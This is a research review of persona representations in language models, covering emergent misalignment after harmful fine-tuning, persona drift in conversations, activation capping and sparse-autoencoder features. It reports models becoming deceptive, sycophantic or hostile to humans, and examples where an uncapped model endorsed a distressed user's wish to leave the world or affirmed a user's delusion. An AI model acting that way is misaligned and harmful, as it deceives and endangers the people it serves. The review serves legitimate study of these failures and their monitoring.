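*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* argues for a shared structure that has more than one dimension and extends to code. The original Qwen2.5-14B reads the same response twice, once after a prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the speaker as cautious. Because the response is the same both times, any difference in the activations comes from the description. The four main dimensions of these differences form a "persona subspace" for each of four subject areas.

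Pairs of these subspaces have an average overlap of 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance. An overlap of 0.5 could mean that two subspaces have two identical dimensions and two perpendicular ones, or that all their dimensions lie 45° apart. The paper reports angles of about 45°, so the subject areas share a good deal without being the same. Some of the overlap may come from using similar descriptions of the speaker in every area. The number four is a setting of the method, so it is not evidence of how many axes there are.

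Removing the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to a model without harmful fine-tuning raised its rate from zero to as much as 45.4%. The subspace overlaps with the assistant direction (their average cosine is 0.565), but removing only the part perpendicular to that direction still lowered the rate to zero.

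However, the model fine-tuned without the subspace also failed to learn the bad advice itself. The intervention may have prevented it from representing any reckless adviser, leaving it nothing to generalise. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning instead eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so some of the fine-tuned model's misalignment may come from outside the subspace.

### Which behaviours change together

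If fine-tuning moved every model along one axis, a single score would predict all its bad behaviours. Domingues and colleagues tested this on 104 fine-tuned models, made from eight open models and 13 datasets. They measured eight behaviours, leaving out test questions from the same field as the training data. For each behaviour, they computed the rise in its rate as a share of the largest possible rise:

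Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it. If a model hallucinates on 20% of questions before fine-tuning and on 60% afterward, Δ is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets for four of the behaviours and five of the models.

| Model | Anti-human sentiment | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.462 | 0.730 | 0.438 | 0.641 |
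| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.354 | 0.406 | 0.127 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.235 | 0.320 | 0.223 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.254 | 0.271 | 0.005 | 0.583 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.066 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.425 |

In Gemma-3-4B, hallucination and hostility to humans rose, while sycophancy hardly changed. In Gemma-4-31B, deception was almost the only trait that rose, though its Δ looks large partly because the model already gave deceptive answers to about 70% of the questions.

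The usual measure of emergent misalignment is the share of misaligned replies to eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues. Its rank correlation with the average of the eight behaviours was 0.84, but it left 40.5% of the variance in the full profiles unexplained. It explained 79% of the variance in anti-human sentiment and 77% in hallucination, but only 43% in sycophancy and 28% in deception. So of the three traits that most persona-vector studies examine, malice and hallucination rise together here more reliably than either does with sycophancy.

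A longer version with 56 questions left 35.8% of the variance unexplained. If the fit is linear, the first principal component of the profiles must explain at least the other 64%, because no straight line can explain more than it does. As with the side effects Ong and colleagues reported, this limits the participation ratio to about 2.4, which supports the milder version of the one-axis view.

The dominant axis may reflect differences between models more than relationships between traits. Average Δ over all behaviours ranged from 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, which hardly changed on any dataset, to 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B. Differences this large make every behaviour correlate with every other when the models are pooled. An analysis within one model would remove this effect, though 13 datasets would give only a rough estimate.

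### A malicious persona or a weaker grip on personas

Marks and colleagues' account of personas offers a simple explanation of emergent misalignment: bad answers are more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character than from a competent assistant, so training on them shifts the model toward such a character. Some of Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. For example, a reasoning model they had rewarded for insecure code mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

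But a model with a single malicious persona should describe itself as malicious. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but identified as aligned AI systems. Harmful behaviour and self-description can thus change separately, much as they did when Kocielnik and colleagues steered models toward risk-taking.

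Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models behave differently from models prompted to act maliciously. Fine-tuned models gave more malicious replies to prompts whose activations were closer to those of the training data. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, but only −0.08 in a comparison of four models given malicious system prompts. These correlations are for groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the relationship was strongest, so the link for single prompts is probably weaker. The result shows that the strength of the effect varies, but it is also compatible with one persona that appears more readily in familiar contexts. The cosines are better evidence that the direction varies too.

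Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to tell personas apart. They had four large models answer a questionnaire about moral values as each of 100 characters, ten times per question. After fine-tuning on insecure code, answers moved to the ends of the scale. In GPT-4o, the share of extreme answers rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. The consistency of each character's answers to the same question also fell, by 75% on average with insecure code and 60% with secure code, so much of this drop came from fine-tuning in general.

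They then used the participation ratio to count the directions that separate 1,000 personas in Qwen3-235B. The calculation subtracts the personas' average, so shifting them all equally toward malice would not change the ratio. At the last of the model's 94 layers, the ratio was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, and about 7 percentage points of this drop were specific to insecure code. Averaged over all layers, the drop specific to insecure code was only about half a percentage point.

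Even the larger figure is a small change, which would turn 20 effective dimensions into about 18. It could also happen without the personas losing any distinction between them. Suppose ten axes each have a variance of 1, which gives a ratio of 10. If fine-tuning doubles the variance along one of them, for instance because some characters become much more malicious than others, the ratio falls by 7%, to 11²/(4 + 9) ≈ 9.3, even though all ten axes remain.

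Each condition also had only one training run, and both kinds of training badly damaged this model. On a scale from 0 to 100, the coherence of its ordinary replies fell from 98.8 to 51.2 with insecure code and to 45.6 with secure code. The questionnaire answers are better evidence that fine-tuning made the models less able to maintain personas. Most of the fine-tuned models rated all the moral values highly when they answered without a role. The original models rated care and fairness low when they played toxic characters, so a switch to one of these characters would not explain the high ratings.

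### How much is an artefact

Emergent misalignment is sensitive to details of the data and the test. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice caused misalignment, as in earlier studies. About 40 safe examples then seemed to remove it, and further risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, returning to risky advice made the model misaligned again.

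Wang and colleagues found that a small amount of correct health advice almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code. If good behaviour in one field cancels bad behaviour in another, the two fields presumably share an axis. But the correction may depend on something as superficial as length, so experiments need to control for length before they can support that inference.

Rao and colleagues also found no internal signal that reliably accompanied misalignment. They tracked the direction in which the weights changed during training, and sudden shifts in that direction did not match the rise in misaligned replies. This is not evidence against a shared direction in the activations, which they did not measure.

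The tests are also sensitive to small changes in the prompt. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, malice scores for the same question varied by an average of 51 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. The contrast that defined the effect, between insecure code and the same code with an educational purpose, does not always appear. In the Qwen2.5-14B experiments in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuning on insecure code gave misalignment rates of 1.8% to 5.2%, and fine-tuning on the educational version gave 4.5% to 8.0%.

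Still, the effect as a whole is real. The same paper compared a model trained on bad data from four fields with one trained on harmless data with the same number of tokens and spread of fields. The first gave misaligned replies 26.9% of the time and the second 1.0%. Domingues and colleagues likewise found almost no misalignment after training on good answers to the same prompts.

A weaker ability to maintain a persona cannot be the whole explanation either, since adding a direction to an otherwise unchanged model is enough to make it malicious. It may explain why so many behaviours deteriorate at once, because a model that cannot maintain its assistant character could become worse in several unrelated ways. A malicious persona fits the steering results best, but there would have to be more than one such persona, or one with separable parts, to explain the insecure-code direction and deception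 that rises without sycophancy. Repeating Li and colleagues' comparison on models that code and advice had misaligned equally strongly would show whether the two kinds of misalignment have separate directions.

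## How models move away from the Assistant persona in conversation

A model can leave its default character during a conversation, without fine-tuning or any other change to its parameters. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift. They measured it with the Assistant Axis, the direction from the average of many role-played characters to the default assistant.

### Drift in simulated conversations

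Lu and colleagues tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. For each kind, they wrote five user profiles, and a language model suggested 20 topics per profile. One profile was a perfectionist graduate student who turns to a chatbot late at night, when no therapist is available. Another language model then played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The researchers did this with each of three models as the user (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5). The models under test had no system prompt, and so no instruction to play a character.

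For each turn, the researchers averaged the activations over the reply's tokens and projected the average onto the axis. The models stayed near the Assistant end throughout coding conversations and mostly stayed there in writing conversations, but they moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This pattern held for all three models and all three simulated users, though the details varied. Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, probably because users asked for particular creative voices, and Llama drifted most in philosophy.

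The simulated user in these conversations was told that its purpose was "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model, so the conversations are not a neutral sample of what people ask, and drift with real users could be smaller. The instructions were the same for all four kinds of conversation, so they do not explain why therapy differs from coding.

### Position follows the latest message

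To find out what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues turned about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A linear regression on the embeddings predicted well where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but barely predicted how far that reply would be from the previous one (R² of 0.10). The researchers also grouped similar messages and examined the groups whose replies fell closest to either end of the axis.

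| Messages followed by replies far from the Assistant end | Messages followed by replies near it |
|---|---|
| Pressing the model to reflect on its own workings | Requests for a bounded task, such as a checklist |
| Demanding to know what its experience is like | Technical questions |
| Asking for a specific authorial voice | Editing and refinement |
| Disclosing emotional vulnerability | Practical how-to questions |

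They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on its earlier position. This makes "drift" a slightly misleading word, because the model seems to follow the conversation rather than move away on its own. One of their case studies fits this reading. They told Qwen to play an information broker who deals in insider trading, and its position dropped. It rose again as the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

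The R² of 0.10 for changes in position is what we would expect even if the latest message fully determined the model's position. A change depends on both the latest message and the one before, but the regression used only the latest. If the positions that successive messages lead to have a correlation of ρ, the latest message can explain (1 − ρ)/2 of the variance in the changes. Conversations tend to stay on one subject, so ρ is probably high, and a ρ of 0.8 would give an R² of exactly 0.10.

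The higher figures may partly reflect the kind of conversation. If the regression pooled all four kinds, an embedding that revealed only whether the user was talking about code or grief would already predict much of the position. Repeating the regression within each kind would show how much the individual message matters.

### Distance and harm

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether moving away from the Assistant end affects a model's behaviour. The first turn gave the model one of 275 roles and one of ten harmless questions, which made 2,750 openings. In the second turn, they tried 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack, after each opening. The model's position relative to the Assistant end in the first turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful replies in the second, depending on the model. Position therefore accounts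 for only 15% to 27% of the variance in that rate.

The correlation is moderate partly because models far from the Assistant end gave harmful replies only some of the time, while models near it very rarely did. For example, the angel and the demon are about equally far from the assistant. Suppose that a second axis, perpendicular to the first, runs from cruel to kind, and that the assistant is at (3, 1), the angel at (−2, 2) and the demon at (−2, −3). A monitor that used only the first coordinate would flag the angel along with the demon, because both are at −2. Lu and colleagues interpret distance from the assistant as making harmful traits possible, not as a harmful trait in itself.

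### Activation capping

If harm is rare near the Assistant end, a developer could try to keep the model there. Ordinary steering adds the same push to every activation, whether or not the model has moved. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues introduce, pushes only when the projection falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h on v. Despite its name, the method sets a minimum of τ for this projection. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection is 8, then 8 − 5 = 3, the smaller of 3 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. If the projection is 2, then 2 − 5 = −3, and subtracting −3v adds 3v, which raises the projection to 5. Everything perpendicular to the axis stays the same.

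The researchers tried several floors, based on 912,000 replies from default and role-playing models. The best was close to the average projection of the default assistant's replies. Many ordinary replies must fall below that average, so capping probably shifts them slightly too. Capping had a useful effect only when applied to several layers at once (46–53 of 64 in Qwen and 56–71 of 80 in Llama).

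On harmful role-play prompts like those in the steering experiments, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. Most replies to such prompts are harmful without intervention, so roughly a quarter to a third would still be harmful with capping. Scores on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence did not fall, and some settings raised them slightly. The researchers chose the layers and the floor using results from these same tests, so the figures may be a little optimistic. Capping along the first principal component of the role vectors reduced harmful replies less, although ordinary steering along the two directions had similar effects.

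Capping also changed the replies in conversations that had gone wrong without any jailbreak. In one, a simulated user became convinced they had discovered a new kind of AI mind and mentioned that relatives were worried. Without capping, Qwen replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." With capping, it answered more cautiously. In another, a user in distress told Llama they wanted to leave the world behind, and Llama endorsed the idea. With capping, Llama recognised signs of serious distress and encouraged the user to seek contact with other people.

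In these examples, the researchers changed the position and the behaviour changed too, which is better evidence that position contributes to the behaviour than a correlation would be. But the researchers replayed the original user messages, which had escalated in response to the uncapped replies. A user who received the capped replies from the beginning might not have written the later messages.

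### Long coding sessions

Simulated coding conversations of 15 turns are short compared with real ones, in which an AI agent may work for hours. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from 29 volunteers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. Most of the sessions were software work, and the longest had 2,484 user turns.

To avoid altering the session with personal questions, the researchers copied the conversation at a chosen point, asked the copy one question, and then discarded the copy. The main questions were about the model as a programmer, such as what its favourite programming language is or whether it ever gets tired of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 (a personal claim with no hedging) to 3 (fully assistant-like, such as saying it has no preferences). As a control, the researchers asked the same question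 after meaningless filler text of the same length. The drift gap is the score after the filler minus the score after the real session.

Twenty-three models from ten organisations each received the same session of 1,242 user turns. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of them, but it varied widely, even between models from the same company.

| Model | After filler | After the real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
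| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

A gap near zero can mean that a model disclaimed preferences in both conditions, as Llama 3.3 did, or that it freely expressed them in both, as Claude Opus 4.1 did, and so had little room to drift. Ding and colleagues describe Opus 4.1 as an unexplained exception among Anthropic's models, but its low score after filler explains at least part of the exception. Among newer models, which they tested on ten sessions each, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

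The change did not build up gradually. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was already 0.68 after a single step of the agent's work. In Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.04 after five steps and 0.68 after 25. Across all 57 sessions, the gap declined slightly from the first third to the last. Agents periodically replace old parts of a long conversation with a summary, and across 169 cases this made almost no difference to the gap on average. Sessions with shuffled content and unrelated sessions both had about the same effect as the original ones. This suggests that the models respond to real coding work in general rather than to anything that happened in a particular session.

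The measured size of the drift depends on the judge. Over the whole collection, the main judge put the average gap in Claude Sonnet 5 at about 0.17, but a panel of five judges put it at 0.04, with individual averages from −0.12 to 0.17. The judges agreed that Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, so comparisons between models are more reliable than estimates of the drift's size. In the 23-model comparison, every model read a session that Claude had written, so part of the gap may come from imitating Claude's way of talking.

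Lu and colleagues found that coding keeps a model near the Assistant end, but they measured replies to coding requests, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask something personal. This difference may explain why the results can seem to conflict, even for Qwen 3 32B, which both groups tested and which had a positive gap in all 57 sessions. If position depends mostly on the latest message, a model can behave like the default assistant while coding and still answer a personal question differently because of the earlier coding.

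Drift in these sessions also affected some aspects of character more than others. In six models with clear drift, the gap was 0.63 for questions about the relationship with the user, such as "Are we friends?", but only 0.09 for questions about identity, such as "Are you a person?" The models became more likely to talk as if they had tastes and friends, but hardly changed how they described what they were.

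A short reminder reversed most of the change. It told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and gave an example of a terse answer to an unrelated request. In Sonnet 5, it raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91. However, the reminder practically dictates the highest-scoring answers, so the increase shows that the model still follows instructions, not that it has returned to its earlier state. Reminders of the same form about unrelated matters, such as unit conversions, also raised the score, to between 1.90 and 2.16.

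Ding and colleagues also tried to reverse the drift in Qwen 3 32B by steering along the Assistant Axis at layer 32. As they increased the strength, the projection moved back toward its value without the coding session, but the model's behaviour did not recover, and its behaviour score fell by 0.24. They tested only four strengths, including zero, at a single layer, and capping had needed several layers, so a different intervention might have worked.

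### Where models settle when they talk to each other

When two AI models talk, there is no human user to bring them back to a task. Anthropic reported in 2025 that conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 often moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols, which it called the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends toward from many starting points. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors in more ordinary conversations, using 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They measured the embeddings of the replies rather than internal activations, so their results concern what the models wrote.

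When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies began near those of other models and moved toward a region of its own. When the researchers repeated some debates with different random seeds, each model's replies moved to a region similar to the one they reached before. The models also separated when they debated without assigned sides. These results are reasonable evidence that the region a model's replies move toward depends on the model.

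The statistic that Ko and Geiping use to confirm the separation is much weaker. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own replies. They treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation, and the values ranged from 1.50 to 4.08. But the average squared distance between two groups always equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres, so the ratio cannot be below 1. Four of the eight models scored below 2, which is the score for two groups with the same centre and the same spread.

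In debates between different models, each usually ended up between its own region and its partner's. On a scale where 0 is the model's own endpoint and 1 is its partner's, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least (0.27 on average) and GPT-4.1 nano moved most (0.67). Models also picked up some of their partners' habits. Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more. Partners of GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering.

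The models also moved off the line between the two endpoints, by about 0.8 of the distance between them. Ko and Geiping take this as evidence that the interaction is more than averaging along one dimension. Some of this movement is surely chance, since an embedding has 384 dimensions and any random difference between two replies will lie mostly off a given line. Comparing two debates between a model and a copy of itself would show how much. Changes in the models' habits are easier to interpret. A model that leaves its usual behaviour may become more flattering with one partner, but with another it may become more preoccupied with the conversation itself. These are different changes, though both could count as drift.

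### Splitting activations into features

A position on the Assistant Axis is a single number, which cannot show what a model has gained or lost. *Many Are My Names* looks for the components with sparse autoencoders, the tool that OpenAI's researchers used to find persona features in fine-tuned models. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The directions d and the constant b are the same for every activation, while the strengths f vary and are never negative. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce the activation accurately while keeping almost all the strengths at zero. A direction and its strength are together called a feature. Because only a few features are active at a time, they are often easier to interpret than the raw numbers. One might be active when the text is about dogs, and another when the model comforts someone.

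The researchers used autoencoders with about 65,000 features for layers 9, 17 and 22 of Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. They had the model reply to emotional messages as itself and as four characters: Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; and a dog named Poppy. They also had it write stories about characters with strong emotions. They kept features that were active often enough, differed between these settings and did not depend on the exact wording of the prompt. Then they steered the model with each feature, had an LLM judge describe the effect, and discarded features whose effect was not consistent. This left 108, 225 and 196 features at the three layers.

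Of these, 15 made the model's text more like the Assistant's. They fall into three kinds.

| Kind | Effect of steering | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summoning | The Assistant interrupts a role or story, for example to explain how it would play the character | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Traits | A character keeps its identity but offers help, reassures or comforts the user | 1 | 4 | 1 |
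| Nature | A character describes itself as artificial or as a language model | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The effects become narrower in later layers. A feature at layer 9 gives characters a general sense of being an AI, while one at layer 22 represents the fact that Gemma is Google's language model. The researchers steered with 50 random directions per layer, and none had any of these three effects.

### What role-played characters keep

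The Assistant's features stay partly active when the model plays a character. On average, the trait features were active in 82% of the Assistant's replies and 57% of the characters' replies. The feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every character, even a dog. An early feature for being artificial was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the character. When the model wrote stories, nearly all the trait and nature features were active in at most 2.2% of samples. *Many Are My Names* concludes that a role-played character is the Assistant with additions, while a character in a story lacks the Assistant at its core. The researchers found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B.

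A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the validation feature could be active when the model answers an emotional message, whether it speaks as the Assistant or as a character. Both were replying to a joyful or angry message from the user, whereas a request for a story contains no such message. This would not explain why the feature for being a language model is active when Gemma plays a dog, so that feature is better evidence for a shared core.

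The characters also resemble the Assistant in different ways. Jane shares the most features of tone and subject matter with it, but the robot has the strongest Assistant features. Which of them is closer depends on whether we compare style or identity, and a single axis would have to combine both.

### Immersive simulation mode

The researchers also found features that seem to control whether the model speaks as a character or as an assistant describing one. They call speaking as a character "immersive simulation mode". The table gives the share of samples in which the two clearest features for this mode in Gemma, both at layer 9, were active at least once.

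| Setting | Feature 4360 | Feature 133 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| Jane | 98.3% | 45.0% |
| The other three characters | 90.8–100% | 97.5–100% |
| Story on request | 100% | 100% |
| Continuing a story without a request | 20.5% | 100% |

Feature 4360 seems to mark the start of a requested performance, while feature 133 remains active as the character speaks. Steering toward either one makes the prose more literary and the character more vivid. Steering away brings back the Assistant's voice, often with an introductory remark before the story. Several other narrative features have the same effects in both directions, so the Assistant's manner appears to weaken as immersion increases.

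This mode sometimes switches on when nobody has asked for a role. In ordinary Assistant conversations, feature 133 was active in up to 23% of those where the user expressed stress and 16% of those with anger. The emotions that triggered it were more often about the user or the model than about a third person. In some of these replies, Gemma used theatrical language and stage directions. Steering it away from the mode made the replies more normal.

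To see how the mode develops, the researchers ran ten-turn conversations with 12 emotional openings and 12 neutral ones. With the emotional openings, Gemma entered the mode immediately and stayed in it, averaging 72% of its role-play level. Llama-3.1-8B started at zero and reached its role-play level by the fourth turn. With neutral openings, the mode stayed almost completely off in both models. Gemma's immediate response is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen the emotional openings for activating the mode in Gemma. Llama's gradual change is more informative, though in three of the 12 conversations it kept giving safety refusals instead of adopting the strange style.

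*Many Are My Names* links this mode to the drift that Lu and colleagues observed. The link is plausible because the triggers are similar and because steering with the narrative features moved Gemma along a direction between the Assistant and the four characters. The researchers had built this direction in the same general way as the Assistant Axis. A direct test would track both the mode and the original axis during the same therapy-like conversations.

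### One direction or a bundle

These results make the Assistant a bundle of features, but they do not make the Assistant Axis wrong. Averaging the autoencoder's formula over the Assistant's replies, averaging it again over the role-played ones, and subtracting gives

a ≈ (change in average f₁) · d₁ + (change in average f₂) · d₂ + …

The axis is therefore a weighted sum of all the features that differ between the Assistant and other characters. As long as these features rise and fall together, the sum is a good measure of each one. The number of features is less certain, because it depends on the researchers' thresholds and because an autoencoder often splits one feature into two or three. The three kinds of Assistant feature are the researchers' own labels for the effects of steering, so they do not show that the Assistant has exactly three dimensions.

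When features don't change together, different changes in a model's character can give the same position along the axis. Suppose there are only three features, all perpendicular and of length 1: comforting the user, identifying as an AI, and immersion. The default assistant has strengths of (2, 2, 0) and other characters average (1, 1, 1), so the axis is the difference, (1, 1, −1). One model keeps comforting the user but stops identifying as an AI, which gives (2, 0, 0). Another keeps both features but becomes fully immersed, which gives (2, 2, 2). Both have a dot product of 2 with the axis, compared with 4 for the default assistant, so a monitor that uses only the dot product cannot tell them apart.

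Capping also changes both models in the same way, adding two thirds of the axis, or (0.67, 0.67, −0.67), to bring each back to 4. The first model ends up at (2.67, 0.67, −0.67), so it comforts the user more than the default assistant does but has recovered only a third of its identity as an AI. Something like this may have happened when Ding and colleagues steered Qwen back along the axis and its answers did not recover.

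## Why directions may not correspond to separate traits

A persona vector can be understood simply as a tool that detects or changes a behaviour. A more ambitious interpretation is that it is a component of the model's character, and that the right set of vectors would describe the whole character. This interpretation needs a separate argument, because a vector could work as a tool for many reasons without being a component of character.

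### The case for a structured persona space

Beckmann and Butlin make this argument to answer a question in the philosophy of mind called the individuation problem. If a language model has anything like beliefs and desires, which entity has them? The same model takes part in many conversations at once, on many computers, so the candidates include the model itself, each computer that runs it, and the "virtual instance", meaning the model as it takes part in one conversation. The answer matters for the welfare of AI systems, because an entity without reasonably coherent preferences would hardly have interests to protect. A virtual instance may lack that coherence, since a helpful assistant can become hostile within a single conversation.

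They propose that personas could help draw the boundaries, on the basis of three hypotheses:

- Gateway features: a persona vector is a single direction that shapes behaviour in most or all contexts.
- Persona space: the vectors together form a space with few dimensions, and a position in it specifies the model's general dispositions.
- Persona regions: the space contains separate, stable regions that correspond to coherent characters. The model tends to move into these regions and to stay there.

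Their main evidence for gateway features is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code also gives harmful medical advice. They argue that insecure code could hardly teach a model to do this, so the disposition must already exist and fine-tuning must give access to it. They also describe a simple way this could happen. A common fine-tuning method can learn to add a constant vector b to the residual stream. If b = αv, where v is a persona vector, fine-tuning is equivalent to steering with v.

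They rely on Lu and colleagues' component counts as evidence for persona space, and they acknowledge that these come from one study of 275 roles in fairly small models. They suggest three examples of persona regions: the assistant, a malicious persona and "Aura", the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the conscious being that some users believe they have found in a chatbot.

If such regions exist, there are two new candidates for what counts as a mind. On the instance-persona view, a mind lasts as long as one conversation stays in one region. On the model-persona view, the mechanisms behind a region make up a single mind, wherever they are active. If a user loses their account and prompts the same model back into the Aura region in a new conversation, the model-persona view implies that they have found the same Aura again.

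Beckmann and Butlin do not choose between these views and the virtual instance. They compare a change of persona to what happened to Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. People usually regard him as the same person afterward, partly because he kept his memories. A model that changes persona also keeps access to its earlier activations in the conversation.

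### From few dimensions to distinct personas

Ordinary text may also vary along few dimensions, which would weaken Beckmann and Butlin's case for treating the small number of dimensions as a sign of real structure. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured this variation for another purpose in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Across 200 ordinary prompts, they found more than negligible variation along only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B.

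These counts are not directly comparable with Lu and colleagues' 4 to 19 components, which cover only 70% of the variance. Reaching 70% in the ordinary prompts would presumably take far fewer than 57 components, and 200 prompts can span at most 200 dimensions. Still, the counts show that low dimensionality alone is not a sign of persona structure. A better control would average a model's replies on each of 275 topics, run the same PCA, and test whether topics need more components than roles.

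A space can be truly low-dimensional and still have no separate regions. Height and weight, for example, are two dimensions, but adults do not fall into a few distinct sizes with gaps between them. The model-persona view depends on such gaps, because without them there is no principled way to decide whether two conversations have reached the same persona.

The evidence for separate regions is mixed. Beckmann and Butlin point out that models fine-tuned on bad medical advice and on dangerous sports advice ended up with similar misalignment directions, but Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on insecure code produced a very different one. Beckmann and Butlin also argue that a model tends to stay in the assistant region, since moving it out takes conversational pressure. If so, a model's earlier position should strongly affect its next one, but Lu and colleagues concluded that position depends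 mostly on the latest message.

A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests some persistence. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had come to speak as Aura. For each token, a model stores vectors that attention uses when processing later tokens. The researchers shifted these stored vectors toward the assistant by about 15%, at layers 32–47 and only for the model's own replies. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the model always called itself a ghost in the machine without the edit and a language model with it. On 12 further questions, the edit lowered the average score from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (assistant) to 9 (Aura).

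The model therefore seems to reconstruct its persona partly from its earlier replies. But this would also happen in a smooth space without regions if the model tended to stay near its previous position. One could test for regions by starting conversations at many intermediate positions and checking whether they move toward the same few endpoints.

Another of their experiments suggests that a direction may not always measure the model's own character. They kept Qwen near the assistant end of the axis while it wrote its replies, but not while it read the user's messages. While it read, its position along the axis was nearly the same as without the intervention. They suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user while reading the user's messages. If so, a projection onto the axis describes the model's persona at some tokens and the user at others.

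### One direction that steers four tasks

The ambitious reading also assumes that the model treats directions in a simple way. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tests two assumptions that Chris Olah of Anthropic had spelled out:

- Intensity as scaling: the longer the vector, the more strongly the feature is present.
- Composition as addition: the sum of two features' vectors represents both features together.

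Hewitt's first experiment used gradient descent, which adjusts a vector in small steps to improve a score, to find one direction that steers a model toward four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment. The vector steers toward a different task at each of four strengths, and not toward the other three. In the second experiment, two vectors each steer toward a different task, but their sum steers toward an unrelated third task.

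If persona vectors behaved like this, a vector that produced malice at α = 1 could produce sycophancy at α = 2, and "the malice direction" would be the wrong name for it. Adding a vector for humour to one for warmth could produce responses that are neither funny nor warm.

Ordinary parts of a neural network can produce this behaviour. Suppose later layers read two numbers, x and y, from the activation and compute the three quantities below. They set negative results to zero, as many networks do.

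| Vector added | Task 1: max(0, x − 2y) | Task 2: max(0, y − 2x) | Task 3: max(0, x + y − 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1), their sum | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Units of the same kind can also be combined to respond only to a limited range of strengths α. For example, max(0, α − 1) − 2 max(0, α − 2) + max(0, α − 3) is 1 at α = 2, but 0 when α ≤ 1 or α ≥ 3. Several such combinations, each with its own range, would give one direction different effects at different strengths.

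### Whether this applies to persona vectors

Hewitt's vectors behave this way because an optimiser searched for vectors that do. In a model like Qwen2.5-7B, the optimiser could adjust 3,584 numbers to meet a few goals. Its success shows that such vectors exist, but not that they are common or that a vector computed as a difference of averages is likely to be one of them.

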